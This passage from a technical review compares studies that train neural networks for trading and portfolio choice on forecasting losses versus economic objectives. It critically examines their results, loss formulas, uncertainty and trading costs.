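$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{s^2} + \log s^2 ,$$

a squared error that counts for less when the network expects to be wrong.

The weight of this loss changes during training. Its base value is 4, and it shrinks when the predicted variance is high or when the two branches pull the shared numbers in different directions. If the variance equals its typical early value, the weight falls to 37 per cent of the base. If the agreement between the branches' gradients is also 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, the weight falls to 60 per cent of that, or 0.88.

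Liu and colleagues tested the method from January 2019 to August 2021. The table gives total returns in per cent, averaged over ten random starts.

| Stocks | Adaptive weight | Fixed weight | No forecasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 30 stocks | 75.3 | 65.2 | 56.1 |
| Japanese TOPIX Core30 | 48.5 | 40.5 | 21.7 |
| Technology stocks and index funds | 173.6 | 164.2 | 158.9 |
| Defensive | 70.2 | 56.1 | 57.4 |
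| High-volatility growth | 305.3 | 214.6 | 224.5 |

The forecasting loss raised returns in all five portfolios when its weight was adaptive, but with a fixed weight it raised them in three and lowered them in two.

The benefit also depends on the formula for the weight. Liu and colleagues tried making the weight inversely proportional to the predicted variance, instead of having it fall exponentially. This version returned 44.0 per cent on the Dow stocks, worse than with no forecasting loss. Another version, which learns the weight during training, returned 57.2 per cent on the Dow stocks, about the same as with no forecasting loss, and 19.5 per cent on the Japanese stocks, slightly less than without that loss.

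All the random starts trade in the same 32 months, much as they shared one period in the test by Fernandes and Desell. The largest gap in the table comes from a six-stock portfolio that includes Nvidia and Tesla, where the total return depends heavily on how much the network held of one or two big winners. The gains are less impressive after adjusting for risk. On the Dow stocks, the forecasting loss and its adaptive weight raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.66 to 0.80, but a single ratio measured over 32 months has a standard error of about 0.6. On the Japanese stocks, the full method had a ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.70 for holding a fund that tracks the index.

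The ablations all keep the trading loss, so they measure what forecasting adds to direct training. They don't include a network trained only to forecast and then given a good position rule.

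## Experiments that change the training objective

DeePM's tests couldn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because none of the models it was compared with fitted a forecast by squared error. Several other studies train similar models on both kinds of objective. The position rule is the hardest thing to keep equal in these comparisons. A network trained directly on an economic objective learns its own position sizes, but the researcher has to choose a rule for turning squared-error forecasts into positions, and a poor choice makes direct training look better.

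### A learned trading rule against a hand-set one

Bengio compared the two methods on 35 large Canadian companies and cash. Each stock had five inputs, two on the business cycle and three on the company's profitability and past price changes. One network with three hidden units scored all the stocks, so it had only 22 parameters. Bengio trained it on four successively longer histories and tested each version on the next 18 months, which gave 72 test months from March 1989 to February 1995. Each purchase or sale cost 1 per cent. The table shows averages over ten random starts, in per cent a year.

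| Training objective | Excess over buy-and-hold, training data | Excess over buy-and-hold, test data | Total return, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.9 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Profit after costs | 19.9 | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| None (buy-and-hold) | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

Both networks kept about a third of their excess return on new data, even though the one trained on profit had fit the past data much more closely.

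However, the two networks used different trading rules. For the squared-error forecasts, Bengio's rule graded each stock good, neutral or bad by comparing its forecast with the average forecast and the interest on cash. It then sold a fraction of the bad stocks and spread the money over the good ones. Bengio set the thresholds by judgement and a few trials on the first training period. The profit-trained network used a smooth version of this rule, with nine parameters that were trained together with the network. The forecasts were also for three months ahead, while the profit criterion included every month's gain.

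In Bengio's gradient argument, the two-stage researcher freezes the forecasts and then tunes the trading rule for profit, but the experiment left out that second step. Tuning the rule's nine parameters on frozen forecasts from a network trained on squared error would have shown how much of the 4.5 points came from the better rule and how much from training the network on profit.

Bengio repeated the comparison on artificial returns, made by adding noise to the output of a network with ten hidden units. The forecasting network still had three, so it was misspecified, and direct training should have an advantage. Direct training earned an average excess return of 6.9 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for training on squared error.

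The reported standard deviations, 1.2 and 1.6 points on the test data, measure differences between random starts. All ten starts traded through the same six years, so these figures understate the uncertainty in the 4.5-point gap. A follow-up by Ghosn and Bengio, *Multi-Task Learning for Stock Selection*, allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty about the market. It trained similar networks on profit with the same 35 stocks and tested them over five years. From the volatilities and beta reported for a single shared network, its return differed from buy-and-hold by about 7.4 percentage points in a typical year, which gives a standard error of 3 points over six years. If the two networks in the first experiment differed from each other by about as much, the gap between them was 1.5 standard errors.

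Ghosn and Bengio also found that a change to the network could matter more than the change of objective. They kept profit training and varied how many parameters the stocks shared:

| Parameters shared between stocks | Yearly return, one hidden layer | Yearly return, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Hidden layers only | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Output layer only | 24.8% | not tested |
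| None | 22.8% | 9.1% |

Giving each stock some parameters of its own added about ten percentage points a year, twice the gain from profit training. But the last row is a reason to doubt all of these numbers. When the stocks shared no parameters, adding a second hidden layer of two units cut the return from 22.8 to 9.1 per cent. The best network had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.247, which over 60 months gives a t-statistic of 1.9. The paper reports t-statistics of 11 to 21 for alpha, far larger than five years of such volatile returns would normally allow.

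### Giving the forecasts an optimiser

Chapados and Bengio gave the squared-error forecasts a much better position rule by passing them to a mean-variance optimiser, whereas the direct network had to learn the portfolio weights itself. The same formula then scaled both portfolios to equal value at risk. This time the forecasts did better than the direct network.

Chapados and Bengio used monthly data on 14 sectors of the Toronto stock index from January 1971 to July 1996, with 75 inputs. They trained networks on the first ten years, tested them on the next twelve months, then added those months to the training data and trained again. They did this for 48 combinations of network size and penalty strength, and measured average monthly profit per dollar of value at risk, after trading costs of 0.1 per cent.

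Averaged over all the combinations, the forecasting networks earned 2.7 cents a month more than direct networks without feedback (t = 3.5) and 2.5 cents more than direct networks that received their previous recommendations as inputs (t = 3.3). These t-statistics assume that 48 networks in 187 months give 8,976 independent observations, although the networks traded the same sectors in the same months. The correct values lie between these figures and about 0.5, which is what both t-statistics would have been if the networks' profits had been perfectly correlated.

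The ranking also depended on the settings. Input decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights on inputs that contribute little. At its two weaker strengths, direct networks with feedback earned 2.2 cents more than the forecasting networks, with a t-statistic of 2.0 that has the same problem. The number of hidden units had a significant effect on direct networks but not on forecasting ones. Chapados and Bengio found this greater sensitivity natural, because a directly trained network has to learn much more.

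Because an investor can't know the best settings in advance, Chapados and Bengio combined the 16 networks of each size into a committee that gave more weight to members with better past results on data they weren't trained on. The table shows these committees' profits. Each Sharpe ratio is the average profit divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the number of years.

| Committee | Profit per dollar at risk, with 2 / 5 / 10 hidden units | Annual Sharpe ratio, with 2 / 5 / 10 hidden units |
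|---|---|---|
| Squared-error forecasts and optimiser | 0.127 / 0.156 / 0.113 | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.55 |
| Direct, with feedback | 0.072 / 0.138 / 0.090 | 0.43 / 0.85 / 0.54 |
| Direct, without feedback | 0.023 / 0.107 / 0.090 | 0.13 / 0.66 / 0.51 |

The forecasting committees earned more in every column, but the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant. The Sharpe ratios are even closer, and with five hidden units the direct committee with feedback has the higher ratio. Chapados and Bengio divided profits by forecast risk, but the forecasting committees were more volatile than the direct ones at the same forecast risk, which lowered their Sharpe ratios. The standard error of these ratios is about 0.25, too large to show which method is better.

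The penalty that pulled the direct networks towards the index weights makes the comparison even harder to interpret, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the objective. The forecasts did worse in the first experiment, which passed them through an improvised rule, and at least as well in the second, which used an optimiser.

### Trading on signs or on sizes

Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained four kinds of model with each of four losses. They used data from 1990 to 2015 for 88 futures contracts on assets including commodities, bonds and currencies. The inputs were past returns over periods from a day to a year, plus several measures of trend. They retrained the models every five years and tested them from 1995 onwards. DeePM later reused much of this design.

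Two of the losses score forecasts. Squared error compares the forecast with the next day's return divided by volatility, and the classification loss scores an estimated probability that the price will rise. In both cases the position is fully long or fully short, depending on the forecast direction. The other two losses are average profit and the Sharpe ratio, and for these the network outputs a position anywhere between −1 and 1. All positions are then divided by the asset's volatility. These are the Sharpe ratios before costs:

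| Model | Sharpe loss | Average profit | Squared error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Small neural network | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| WaveNet (convolutional network) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| LSTM (network with a running memory) | 2.80 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Following the sign of the past year's return gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.19, and holding all the assets gave 0.74. With about 20 years of test data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.22.

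The first three losses give nearly the same results for the linear model. This fits the theory for linear rules, although the theory assumes that both methods take the same positions, and here the positions differ.

The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because both forecasting losses use the same position rule. Squared error beat classification with every model, probably because the more likely direction isn't always the profitable one, as in Skouras's example. Economic training would have looked much stronger if Lim and colleagues had used classification as their only forecasting loss.

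The next cleanest comparison is between training on average profit and training on squared error. Training on profit pushes positions towards their limits, so the network trades much like one that follows the sign of its forecast. Both LSTM portfolios had a volatility of 4.6 per cent a year, which suggests that their positions were similar in size. Training on profit did better by 0.50 for the LSTM, 0.65 for the small network and 0.25 for WaveNet. If the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.5, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.22. These results are evidence for training neural networks on an economic objective, although they still leave out trading costs.

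The LSTM's increase from 1.17 to 2.80 under the Sharpe loss is much larger than the change in any other row. Its volatility was only 1.6 per cent, so it must have taken small positions most of the time. The squared-error network could not do this because the sign rule discarded the size of each forecast, so a forecast of 0.01 standard deviations led to the same trade as a forecast of 1.

Using the squared-error network's forecast itself as the position would have kept the forecast's size. The network forecasts return divided by volatility, and the portfolio formula divides the position by volatility again, so the holding would have been the expected return divided by the variance. In the example with calm and turbulent months, that rule matched the best Sharpe ratio to within rounding error. Lim and colleagues did not test this combination, so the gap between 2.80 and 0.67 reflects both the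 loss and the position sizing.

Position sizing can change the Sharpe ratio substantially. When Lim and colleagues added volatility scaling for the whole portfolio, the Sharpe ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.50 for the Sharpe-trained linear model and from 1.38 to 2.02 for the Sharpe-trained small network. For the linear model, this scaling made far more difference than the choice among the first three losses.

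Their Sharpe loss, like the loss of Koshiyama and colleagues, ignores diversification. It computes a single ratio from one list of every asset's daily profits.

### The same network and position rule

A study can avoid these problems by changing only the loss. In *Improving the prediction of asset returns with machine learning*, Dessain trained the same network with several losses and traded on all the forecasts using the same rule and a trading cost of 0.1 per cent. The data covered 105 large American and European stocks, and the test period ran from 2016 to 2020.

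The most successful loss is squared error with a heavier weight on forecasts of the wrong sign:

$$\mathcal L = \begin{cases} 2.5\,(r - f)^2 & \text{if } r \text{ and } f \text{ have opposite signs,}\\ (r-f)^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like CZAR, it scores each forecast separately, so it's a statistical loss designed with trading in mind. Dessain measured success by average return divided by a measure of tail risk, relative to the same ratio for buying and holding the stock, so buy-and-hold scores 1. The average score over the 105 stocks was 1.59 with the new loss and 0.22 with squared error.

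The trading rule may explain much of this gap. It holds the stock unless the forecast is below −0.2 per cent, so a forecast of zero means holding, and the new loss pushes uncertain forecasts towards zero. Suppose a stock rises by 1 per cent with probability 0.55 and falls by 1 per cent otherwise. Squared error is lowest for a forecast of +0.1 per cent. Under the new loss, raising a small positive forecast improves the fit on 55 per cent of days and worsens it on the other 45 per cent, but errors on the latter count 2.5 times as much, so training lowers the forecast. By the same reasoning, it raises a small negative forecast. When rises and falls are of equal size, the forecast is pushed to zero whenever the probability of a rise is between 29 and 71 per cent, which covers nearly every realistic daily forecast.

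The network had about 190,000 parameters and at most about 5,000 days of training data per stock, so its squared-error forecasts were probably noisy and often fell below the threshold by chance. The investor then sold, paid the trading cost and missed the average rise in share prices. Forecasts closer to zero would have kept the investor in the market. The strategy's return rose from −0.02 to 1.32 times the buy-and-hold return. Holding more often could account for the rise to 1, so only the part above 1 suggests skill. Shrinking the squared-error forecasts toward zero would be an easy way to check this.

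Dessain had no validation set and compared all the losses on the test years. The p-values also changed greatly with a small change in the weight. A rank test against squared error gave a p-value of 0.0000004 with a weight of 2.5 and 0.07 with a weight of 2.25. Both tests treat the 105 stocks as independent. If the results on any two stocks had a correlation of 0.3, the 105 stocks would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

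Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, also kept the network, inputs and position rule fixed. They traded 61 cryptocurrencies once a day, using data from January 2022 to July 2025. The position rule subtracts the average score, so that long and short positions cancel, and limits the portfolio's size. In one experiment, an LSTM scored the coins from their past returns. In another, it set the weights of 20 existing trading signals. Some versions penalized daily turnover outside the range 0.3 to 1. The table shows Sharpe ratios without trading costs.

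| Loss for the LSTM | Scoring coins | Scoring coins, turnover band | Combining signals | Combining signals, turnover band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.46 | −1.43 | 1.02 | 6.14 |
| Sharpe | 1.36 | 0.76 | 5.74 | 6.07 |
| Modified Sharpe | 1.53 | 0.90 | −0.86 | not reported |
| Maximum drawdown (logarithm) | 1.76 | −0.45 | 3.85 | 7.69 |
| Profit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 5.35 | 4.06 |

Without the turnover band, the Sharpe loss beat squared error in both experiments, and Khubiyev and colleagues conclude that squared error is a poor guide to trading profit. But the band, which is unrelated to forecasting, raised the squared-error network's result from 1.02 to 6.14 when the network combined signals, more than the plain Sharpe loss achieved. When the network scored coins, the band made every loss in the table perform worse. Modified Sharpe was among the better losses in the first experiment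 and the worst of all 22 methods in the second.

An ordinary linear regression, which minimises squared error, had the highest ratio for scoring coins, at 2.10, above all the networks. So the squared-error LSTM's poor result may have more to do with how that network trains than with its loss. Khubiyev and colleagues reasonably set the regression aside because it traded a great deal and had large drawdowns over the full period. In the second experiment, one of the 20 signals had a ratio of 8.89 by itself, higher than any combination the networks learned, though an investor could only have identified it afterwards.

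The paper doesn't give the dates of the test. Even if the test covered all three and a half years, each ratio would have a standard error of more than 0.5, and for a single year the standard error would be 1. The first experiment compares 58 strategies, and there are no repeated runs from different random starts. The study includes only coins that were still trading in July 2025, which adds a further bias.

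### Formulas that reward something else

A loss named after an economic measure doesn't always optimise that measure. The Sharpe loss of Khubiyev and colleagues divides average profit by the variance instead of the standard deviation. As they define it, the average and the variance are both calculated across the assets' contributions to profit, so the loss favours profits that are even across coins rather than even over time, as in the usual Sharpe ratio.

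They describe this loss as insensitive to the size of the positions. With the variance in the denominator, it isn't. Doubling every position doubles the average and quadruples the variance, so the ratio halves. To make the loss depend on size and accuracy, they multiply it by the gap between positions and returns:

$$\text{modified Sharpe} = \overline{(w - r)}\;\times\;\frac{\bar p}{\sigma_p^2 + \varepsilon},$$

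where the bar is an average and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the positions $w$ already cancel out, their average is zero and the first factor is just the average return of the coins with its sign reversed. The network can't influence it. In a rising market it also turns the objective upside down. Khubiyev and colleagues recognise that the factor can change sign, and they offer versions with $|w-r|$ or $(w-r)^2$.

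Those versions have a different fault. For a profitable strategy, training that maximises the product can raise it by increasing the gap as well as the ratio, so the term meant to penalise inaccuracy rewards it. With a ratio of 2, for example, increasing the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the product from 1 to 2. Minimising the product instead would reduce the gap but also the ratio. An added penalty, like the squared-error term in the mixed losses of the previous section, avoids this problem.

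Kar, Rajakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Learning Stock Trading Strategies Through Profit Guided Loss Functions*, designed four losses for networks that divide their capital among 50 US stocks. The first one rewards

$$\sum_i \hat V_i \,\operatorname{sign}(O_i)\,\Delta_i ,$$

where $O_i$ is the network's output for stock $i$ and $\hat V_i$ is the share of capital it puts there. This would be the portfolio's profit if $\Delta_i$ were the stock's return. In one version, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the return from one day to the next. If a stock gains 3 per cent today and 1 per cent tomorrow, $\Delta_i$ is −2, and the loss rewards a short position that loses money. In the other version, $\Delta_i$ is the change in price in dollars, so a 1 per cent rise counts ten times as much for a $500 share as for a $50 share.

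The loss with the best results is

$$\mathcal L = 1 - \sqrt{\sum_i \hat V_i \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\max_j \Delta_j}\right)^2 + H^2},$$

where $H$ is an optional output for money kept in cash. The square removes the sign of each stock's move, and the formula doesn't contain the direction of the trade. Switching every position from long to short leaves the loss unchanged. As written, it can teach a network which stocks will move a lot, but not whether to buy or short them.

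Even so, the reported profits are very high. With this loss and dollar price changes, the transformer Crossformer returned 48.6, 51.0 and 51.4 per cent in 2021, 2022 and 2023, while buy-and-hold returned 36.1, −20.6 and 27.8 per cent. Nothing in the formula would lead one to expect a 51 per cent gain in 2022, when the same stocks fell by about a fifth.

The choice of results may be part of the answer. Kar and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of ten training runs, which is legitimate. But they also ran each network with and without the cash output, and their main comparison lists whichever version did better in the test year, which an investor could not have known in advance. DLinear, a simple network, returned 50.9 per cent with the cash output and 4.2 per cent without it in 2021, but 0 per cent with it and 53.9 per cent without it in 2022.

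The comparison also has no model trained on squared error. The baselines are buy-and-hold and five reinforcement-learning methods, which also learn from trading rewards, so the results can't show that training on profit beats training on squared error.

### What trading costs do to the ranking

Trading costs affect these comparisons because the objectives lead to different amounts of trading. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the machine-learning models traded about ten times as much as a portfolio that held every asset. The Sharpe-trained LSTM beat the simple trend rules only when trading cost less than about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent.

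With trading costs of 0.1 per cent, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.91 to −5.31, after scaling to a volatility of 15 per cent. Its average return fell from 45 to −83 per cent a year, which implies daily trades worth about five times the investor's capital. The trades are this large partly because the strategy's volatility before scaling is only 1.6 per cent, so the investor has to multiply every position and trade by nearly ten to reach 15 per cent.

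Lim and colleagues then subtracted the costs from the returns in the training loss. The retrained LSTM had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 after costs, compared with 0.86 for following the sign of the past year's return. At this cost, direct training found a strategy that trades much less but kept almost none of its advantage over the simple sign rule. The paper reports this test only for the Sharpe-trained LSTM, and a squared-error network with a turnover limit might have achieved a similar result.

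In the cryptocurrency study, trading costs would probably have favoured the models trained on economic losses. The linear regression's daily turnover was 1.43 times its portfolio. At 0.1 per cent of the value traded, costs would have been 0.143 per cent a day, enough to use up its profit of 29.6 per cent in 207 days. The Sharpe-trained LSTM's daily turnover was 0.1 times its portfolio, so costs over the same period would have taken about 2 percentage points from its profit of 12.8 per cent.

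Economic objectives have the practical advantage that they can include trading costs, which squared error cannot. But a two-stage researcher can account for costs in the position rule, for example with a no-trade zone. In Bengio's experiment, the profit-trained network's objective included a cost of 1 per cent, while the other network's trading was limited by a fraction set by hand. That difference alone could be worth several percentage points of return a year. At a cost of 1 per cent, for example, a strategy that replaces a quarter of its portfolio each month sells 25 per cent and buys 25 per cent, so it pays 0.5 per cent a month, or 6 per cent a year.

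### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what each study kept the same when it changed the objective.

| Study | Data and test length | Held fixed | Result | Costs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 35 Canadian stocks, 6 years | Network and inputs, but not the trading rule or forecast horizon | Yearly return of 14.2% with profit training, 9.7% with squared error | 1% | Gap of roughly 1.5 standard errors; reported spread covers random starts only |
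| Chapados and Bengio | 14 Canadian sectors, 15.5 years | Inputs, network sizes and risk target, but not the rule for proportions | Squared error ahead on average; no significant difference between committees | 0.1% | Standard error of about 0.25 for each Sharpe ratio |
| Lim and colleagues | 88 futures, about 20 years | Inputs and four kinds of model, but not the position rule | LSTM: 2.80 with Sharpe loss, 0.67 with squared error. Linear model: 1.09 and 1.04 | None when comparing losses | Standard error of about 0.22 for each Sharpe ratio |
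| Dessain | 105 US and European stocks, 5 years | Network, inputs and trading rule | Risk-adjusted return relative to buy-and-hold: 1.59 with the sign-weighted loss, 0.22 with squared error | 0.1% | p-value rises to 0.07 after a small change in the weight; test treats stocks as independent |
| Khubiyev and colleagues | 61 cryptocurrencies, less than 3.5 years | Network, inputs and position rule | LSTM: 1.36 with Sharpe loss, −0.46 with squared error. Linear regression: 2.10 | None | Standard error above 0.5 for each Sharpe ratio; no repeated runs |
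| Kar and colleagues | 50 US stocks, three separate years | No squared-error model to compare | Crossformer returned 49% to 51% a year | None | One year per test; main results use the better of two versions |

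## Evidence from large stock portfolios

The experiments in the previous section trade between 14 and 105 assets. The whole US stock market offers several thousand, and every month adds thousands of new examples of which kinds of company did well. Risk is much harder to learn, because a portfolio's volatility depends on how each stock moves with every other. For 3,680 stocks, the average number in one study below, there are 6.8 million variances and covariances, and forty years of monthly data provide only 480 dates for estimating them.

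Most researchers avoid the problem by sorting stocks by forecast and holding the top and bottom tenths, which ignores risk. Suppose two uncorrelated stocks both have an expected return of 2 per cent a month, with volatilities of 8 and 20 per cent. Holding equal amounts gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.64. Weighting each stock by its forecast divided by its variance raises the ratio to 0.93 without changing the forecasts.

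A large universe of stocks also contains many tiny companies. Equal weighting puts as much money into a company worth $20 million as into one worth $200 billion, although few investors could trade much of the smaller company's stock. Value weighting holds stocks in proportion to their market value, so comparing the two weightings shows how much a result depends on small companies.

### Weights from company characteristics

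Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2005), in *Parametric Portfolio Policies*, avoid estimating the covariance matrix by making each stock's weight a function of the company's characteristics:

$$w_{i,t} = \bar w_{i,t} + \frac{1}{N_t}\,\theta\cdot\hat x_{i,t}.$$

Here $\bar w_{i,t}$ is the stock's share of total market value and $N_t$ is the number of stocks. The list $\hat x_{i,t}$ contains characteristics such as company size, which are rescaled each month to have mean zero and standard deviation one across stocks. The coefficients $\theta$ are the same for every stock and every month. Because the rescaled characteristics average zero, the departures from market weights sum to zero and the weights still sum to one.

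Take four invented stocks and one characteristic, the return over the past year, with $\theta = 1$:

| Stock | Market weight | Past return, rescaled | Policy weight | Next month's return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −1 | 15% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 55% | 3 |
| C | 20% | −1 | −5% | −2 |
| D | 10% | 1 | 35% | 2 |

The market earns 1.1 per cent and the policy earns 2.6 per cent. The difference of 1.5 points is the return on the tilt, which is a managed portfolio like those of Brandt and Santa-Clara. With any other coefficient $\theta$ on the tilt, the policy would have earned $1.1 + 1.5\,\theta$ per cent.

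Brandt and colleagues choose $\theta$ to maximise the investor's average utility over past months,

$$\frac1T\sum_t \frac{(1+p_{t+1})^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $p_{t+1}$ is the portfolio's return and $\gamma$ is risk aversion. With $\gamma = 5$, a loss of 20 per cent lowers utility 2.8 times as much as a gain of 20 per cent raises it.

For one characteristic and mean-variance utility, the solution shows how risk enters. Write $m$ for the market's return and $h$ for the tilt's. Then

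$$\theta = \frac{E[h]}{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

If the tilt averages 0.4 per cent a month with a volatility of 4 per cent and is uncorrelated with the market, an investor with $\gamma = 5$ chooses $\theta = 0.5$. If the market is equally volatile and has a correlation of 0.3 with the tilt, the best $\theta$ falls to 0.2. This choice accounts for covariance without requiring the investor to estimate it for each pair of stocks.

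Brandt and colleagues applied the policy to US stocks from 1964 to 2002, using company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and past return. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, the fitted portfolio returned an average of 24.4 per cent a year with a volatility of 19 per cent, while the market returned 12.0 per cent with a volatility of 16 per cent. Among the 500 largest stocks alone, the portfolio returned an average of 20 per cent with a volatility of 17.6 per cent. Maximising the Sharpe ratio instead of utility led to similar tilts.

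These results are in-sample. In an out-of-sample test, they fitted the coefficients to data up to mid-1983 and traded until 2002. The certainty equivalent, the riskless return the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, was 12.1 per cent a year, compared with 17.7 per cent for coefficients fitted to the later period. They concluded that overfitting didn't explain the gains. But they acknowledge that they had picked three characteristics already known to predict returns. Some of that knowledge came from the test years. They compared the policy with the market, not with a forecast built from the same characteristics.

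### Overfitting a handful of coefficients

Lamoureux and Zhang (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Characteristics and Optimal Portfolios*, found that the same kind of policy overfits severely, even though it has few coefficients. They used data from 1955 to 2018 and tested the fitted policies over 528 months. For an investor with a risk aversion of 2 and a policy with five characteristics, the average certainty equivalent was −42 per cent a month.

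To fix this, they fitted the policy for a more cautious investor than the one who would use it. Training with a risk aversion of 3 raised the same investor's certainty equivalent to 3 per cent a month. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, training on that investor's own utility gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.50 to 1.46 per cent a month, and training with a risk aversion of 10 gave 1.33 to 1.70 per cent.

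The method works because a more cautious objective leads to smaller positions. An investor with low risk aversion borrows heavily based on past averages, and a single month in which the leveraged portfolio loses nearly everything makes its average utility extremely low. Lamoureux and Zhang compared 48 sets of characteristics on the same test months, so the best set's results are partly luck, but that luck can't explain a gap of 45 points a month. An investor who is certain which utility should be used to judge a portfolio may therefore do better by fitting the portfolio to a different utility.

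The choice of characteristics was fragile too. The book-to-market ratio had the largest coefficient in Brandt and colleagues' work, but Lamoureux and Zhang never found it in the best set, because company size and residual volatility (the part of a stock's volatility that market movements don't explain) made it redundant. *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) raises the related objection that investors who use the standard method act as if the estimated coefficients were certain.

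### Equal weights as a benchmark

An equally weighted portfolio requires no estimates. Lamoureux and Zhang cite DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), who found that it generally outperforms optimised portfolios, including those designed to limit estimation error.

The $k/T$ approximation shows how this can happen. Suppose equal weights on 25 assets have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the best possible weights have 0.8. With ten years of data and 24 free parameters, the fitted weights have an expected out-of-sample ratio of $0.64/\sqrt{0.64+2.4} = 0.37$. Even if the investor knows the covariances, the fitted weights need 24 years of data to match equal weights. A policy with three coefficients needs much less data.

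Fletcher (2015), in *Exploring the Benefits of Using Stock Characteristics in Optimal Portfolio Strategies*, compared the policy of Brandt and colleagues with equal weights and with a two-stage method. The data covered the 350 largest UK stocks from July 1991 to December 2012. Each month, Fletcher fitted every method to the previous ten years and charged 0.5 per cent for trading. The two-stage method used the same three characteristics to forecast returns by regression, then passed the forecasts and an estimated covariance matrix to an optimiser that could not short stocks. These are the Sharpe ratios after costs, converted to annual figures:

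| Method | Whole period | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy, short selling allowed | 1.01 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| Direct policy, no short selling | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Forecasts and optimiser, no short selling | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Market-value weights | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

(Fletcher dates the split to the end of 2006. But every strategy's average return over the whole period is exactly midway between its averages for the two parts, so the figures seem to be for equal halves, split in early 2002.)

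The fairest comparison is between the two methods without short selling, and the gap of 0.21 between them isn't statistically significant. The gap also reflects differences in diversification, not only in the objective. The direct policy starts from market weights, so it is diversified by construction. Its largest holding averaged 4 per cent of the portfolio, compared with 30 per cent for the optimiser. A limit on position size might have closed much of the gap.

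The direct policy with short selling had the best Sharpe ratio but traded more than three times the investor's capital each month. Its volatility was so high that an investor with a risk aversion of 5 would have preferred cash. In the second half, neither version of the direct policy significantly beat equal weights. In a separate test on the 100 largest stocks, the advantage disappeared. Fletcher attributes this to characteristics predicting returns less well among the largest companies.

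### One network, two losses

The usual squared-error benchmark is the method of Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who fit one forecasting function to all stocks and months and form long-short decile portfolios from its forecasts. In *AlphaPortfolio*, Cong, Tang and colleagues (2021) quote a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 for the value-weighted version with neural networks.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing portfolio weights with machine learning*, used the data of Gu and colleagues to train a network that outputs portfolio weights. The network takes 94 company characteristics and 74 industry indicators as inputs and has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. They retrained it every year on all the data since 1957 and tested it from 1987 to 2021. For comparison, they trained the same network on squared error with the same inputs and sorted stocks by its forecasts.

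One version of the direct network maximises the portfolio's average return, with limits on the size of the positions. Another also subtracts a penalty for months in which the return $r$ falls below 10 per cent:

$$10\,(0.1 - r)^2 .$$

Yuan and Zhang first tried penalising the squared return in every month, but the penalty on large gains made training unstable. With their one-sided penalty, an extra 0.1 percentage points of return counts four times as much in a month that loses 5 per cent as in a month that gains more than 10 per cent. A higher return never increases this training loss, but it can lower the Sharpe ratio.

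They then built portfolios from each network in several ways. These are the Sharpe ratios before costs:

| Training loss | Network's own weights | Top and bottom tenths, equal weights | Top and bottom tenths, value weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | not reported | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| Portfolio return | 3.66 | 3.49 | 1.51 |
| Portfolio return with penalty | 4.06 | 3.90 | 1.47 |

The column with equal weights is more informative than the headline comparison of Sharpe ratios, 4.06 against 2.64, because it changes only the loss and keeps the network, inputs and position rule the same. That change alone raises the Sharpe ratio from 2.64 to 3.90, and the network's own position sizes add just 0.16. With 35 years of data, chance in the test years can't plausibly account for the gap of 1.26 between the two losses.

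The loss may change the ranking of stocks so much because squared error gives most weight to the most volatile stocks. A stock that typically moves 30 per cent a month contributes nine times as much to the average as one that moves 10 per cent. Squared-error training also rewards a network for predicting whether all stocks will rise or fall together, which doesn't help a long-short portfolio. Yuan and Zhang say that removing the forecasting step reduces overfitting, but this explanation is less likely because both networks have the same number of parameters.

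The figures fit this explanation. Replacing squared error with the return loss without a penalty raised the equal-weighted portfolio's average monthly return from 3.88 to 4.19 per cent and reduced its volatility from 5.10 to 4.16 per cent. The lower volatility accounts for most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio. A network trained on squared error might achieve some of that improvement if each month's average return were subtracted from the targets and each error were divided by the stock's volatility. Yuan and Zhang did not try this, so their result is strong evidence against plain squared error but not against every forecasting loss.

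Each network was trained from a single random starting point, and training always stopped after 30 passes through the data. Averaging several copies of each network would show how much of the gap depends on the starting point.

### Small companies, later years and trading costs

With value weights, the advantage of direct training shrinks to 0.20 without the penalty and 0.17 with it. If the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14, so neither gap is conclusive. Most of the gain, like most of the overall profit, comes from small companies. Yuan and Zhang point out that they didn't train the network for value weighting. That is a reason to include value weights or trading limits in the loss, and it also means the 4.06 result doesn't apply to large investors.

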